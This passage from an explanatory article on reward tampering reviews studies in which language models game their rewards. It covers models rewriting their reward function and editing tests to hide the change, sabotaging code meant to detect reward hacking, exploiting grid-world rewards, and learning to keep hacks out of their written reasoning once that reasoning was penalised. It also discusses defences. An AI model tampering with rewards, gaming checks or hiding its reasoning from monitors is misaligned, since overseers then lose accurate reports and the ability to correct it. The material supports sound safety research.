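Judging outcomes by the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information. In another version of the world, the function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area through the agent's camera, and the agent can add pictures of diamonds to its view. It gets the highest reward by placing fake diamonds over all four squares it can see and walking to the goal area. The reward function is unchanged and still works as specified.

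One solution is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that predicts what it will see after removing the pictures has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function that could read those beliefs would not count the pictures as diamonds. However, the function must interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could get rewards by forming beliefs that the function misreads. The agent must also have no incentive to alter its own prediction model, which requires the same kind of planning rule as before.

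The diagrams show which actions would benefit an ideal agent, but not whether a trained agent would discover those benefits. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn these principles into practical algorithms.

### A curriculum that ended in reward editing

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models could progress from mild cheating to reward tampering. They trained a model on a sequence of increasingly exploitable tasks. Early tasks rewarded it for flattery, such as agreeing with a user's political views. In later tasks, it could earn reward by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

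The final task, used only as a test, let the model see and edit a mock copy of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward. After the full curriculum, the model rewrote that function in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). In seven of those trials, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

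The researchers then retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks, which made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it. Training the model to be harmless didn't eliminate it either.

Tampering at a rate of 0.14% is easy to miss. If trials are independent, a developer who ran 500 of them would have about a 50% chance of seeing no tampering. But a model that performs a million similar tasks would tamper more than 1,000 times.

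The main criticism is that ordinary training might not contain such a curriculum, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* repeated it in October 2026. The review's raters scored the experiment "proceed with caution" on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and would generalise to real use. They treated the low rate as a sign that models rarely make this leap spontaneously, not that models are unable to make it, and judged the evidence "weakly plausible" overall. The review assessed models only up to mid-2025, and by its own account, its choice of influential studies probably favoured striking positive results.

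### Evidence from newer models

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic tasks. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding environments they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. Some cheats only exploited a weak test, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. Another changed how the testing software reported its results, which is closer to tampering.

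As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model kept cheating. The sabotage makes it less clear that a model needs a curriculum of flattery and checklists to progress from exploiting a reward to interfering with oversight. But the researchers had still told the model how to cheat and picked environments where cheating worked.

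The June 2026 study *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* used small grid worlds in which an agent's observed reward differs from a hidden score for doing the intended task. The models saw a text version of the grid and a list of possible actions, but no description of the task. Two of the worlds show the difference between exploiting a reward and corrupting its inputs.

In the boat race, the agent is meant to complete laps but earns points for entering squares marked with arrows. GPT-5-mini often stepped on and off a single arrow, which exploits the reward without altering anything. In the tomato garden, the agent is meant to water plants, but one square makes every plant look watered to the agent, so rewards earned there depend on false observations.

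| Model | Boat race, observed | Boat race, hidden | Tomatoes, observed | Tomatoes, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Approximate maximum | 50 | 45 | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models gained from the false observations in the tomato garden. None came close to the maximum observed reward of about 55, so they hadn't found or settled on the most rewarding form of corruption. Since nobody had told them to water tomatoes, the scores don't show that they knew they were getting around the task. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor way to earn points, and the Qwen model that completed laps did better on both measures. The loop therefore looks as much like poor planning as like cheating.

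Good scores can also be misleading. In a world that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible on the hidden measure, but it had mistaken the square that could interrupt it for an item to collect.

The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. More detailed feedback on individual actions and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem.

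Reports on the newest models mostly concern cheating in general. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the misbehaviour could be. It added to its tests a security exercise that a model can complete only by breaking the rules. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, and warns that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

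*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate of cheating doesn't establish how often models tamper with their reward, which was already too rare in the 2024 experiment for a small test to detect.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

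A training signal can also go wrong without interference from an attacker or the agent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of cheating.

Suppose a designer tries to discourage shortcuts by subtracting 1 point from a model's reward whenever its written reasoning reveals one. If a shortcut gains the model 0.5 points, taking it openly lowers the reward by 0.5 points overall, and taking it without mentioning it raises the reward by 0.5. Honest work leaves the reward unchanged, so the model gets the most reward by taking shortcuts and hiding them.

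The run was small and not part of any production model. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but the solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Most hacks were still visible to someone who read the reasoning carefully, but a developer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

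In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa cite the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for them to learn to conceal hacking this way.

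### Which defences against outsiders still work

Outside poisoning, reward tampering and accidental corruption differ in who benefits and in how large the change can become.

| Cause | Who gains | What limits the total change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside poisoning | The attacker, if the learner adopts the target behaviour | The attacker's access, cost and fear of detection |
| Reward tampering | The agent, in observed reward only | How much of the reward process the agent can reach |
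| Accidental corruption | Nobody by design, though the agent may learn to benefit | How soon the developer notices |

Most robust bandit algorithms assume a limit on the attacker's total corruption of the rewards. In the earlier example, an attacker misled UCB for a million rounds with offsets totalling 88. An agent that rewrites its reward function once, adding 1 to every later reward, causes total corruption of about a million over the same period without tampering again. Guarantees that limit regret in proportion to the corruption are then too loose to be useful. Those algorithms also try to find the action with the highest true reward, while the motive to tamper comes from maximising the observed reward.

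Keeping the reward program on an isolated computer helps prevent both outsiders and the agent from altering it, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Isolation also doesn't protect the program's inputs, so even a perfectly secure program will reward pictures of diamonds taped to the camera lens.

Checking some rewards against a trusted source can protect a bandit algorithm from an outside attacker, and it can also expose tampering by the agent itself. The check must not depend on anything the agent has altered. Recomputing the reward from the same camera image would give the same false result, so someone has to look at the goal area itself. An independent check like this provides the kind of decoupled feedback that makes learning possible in the 2017 theorem.

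Having the agent judge outcomes by its current reward function removes its motive to tamper with that function, but an outsider still has a motive to poison it. This approach can even make poisoning worse, because an agent that anticipates later changes has an incentive to protect a function that an outsider has already corrupted, just as the rock-collecting agent avoided the user who would have corrected its reward function.
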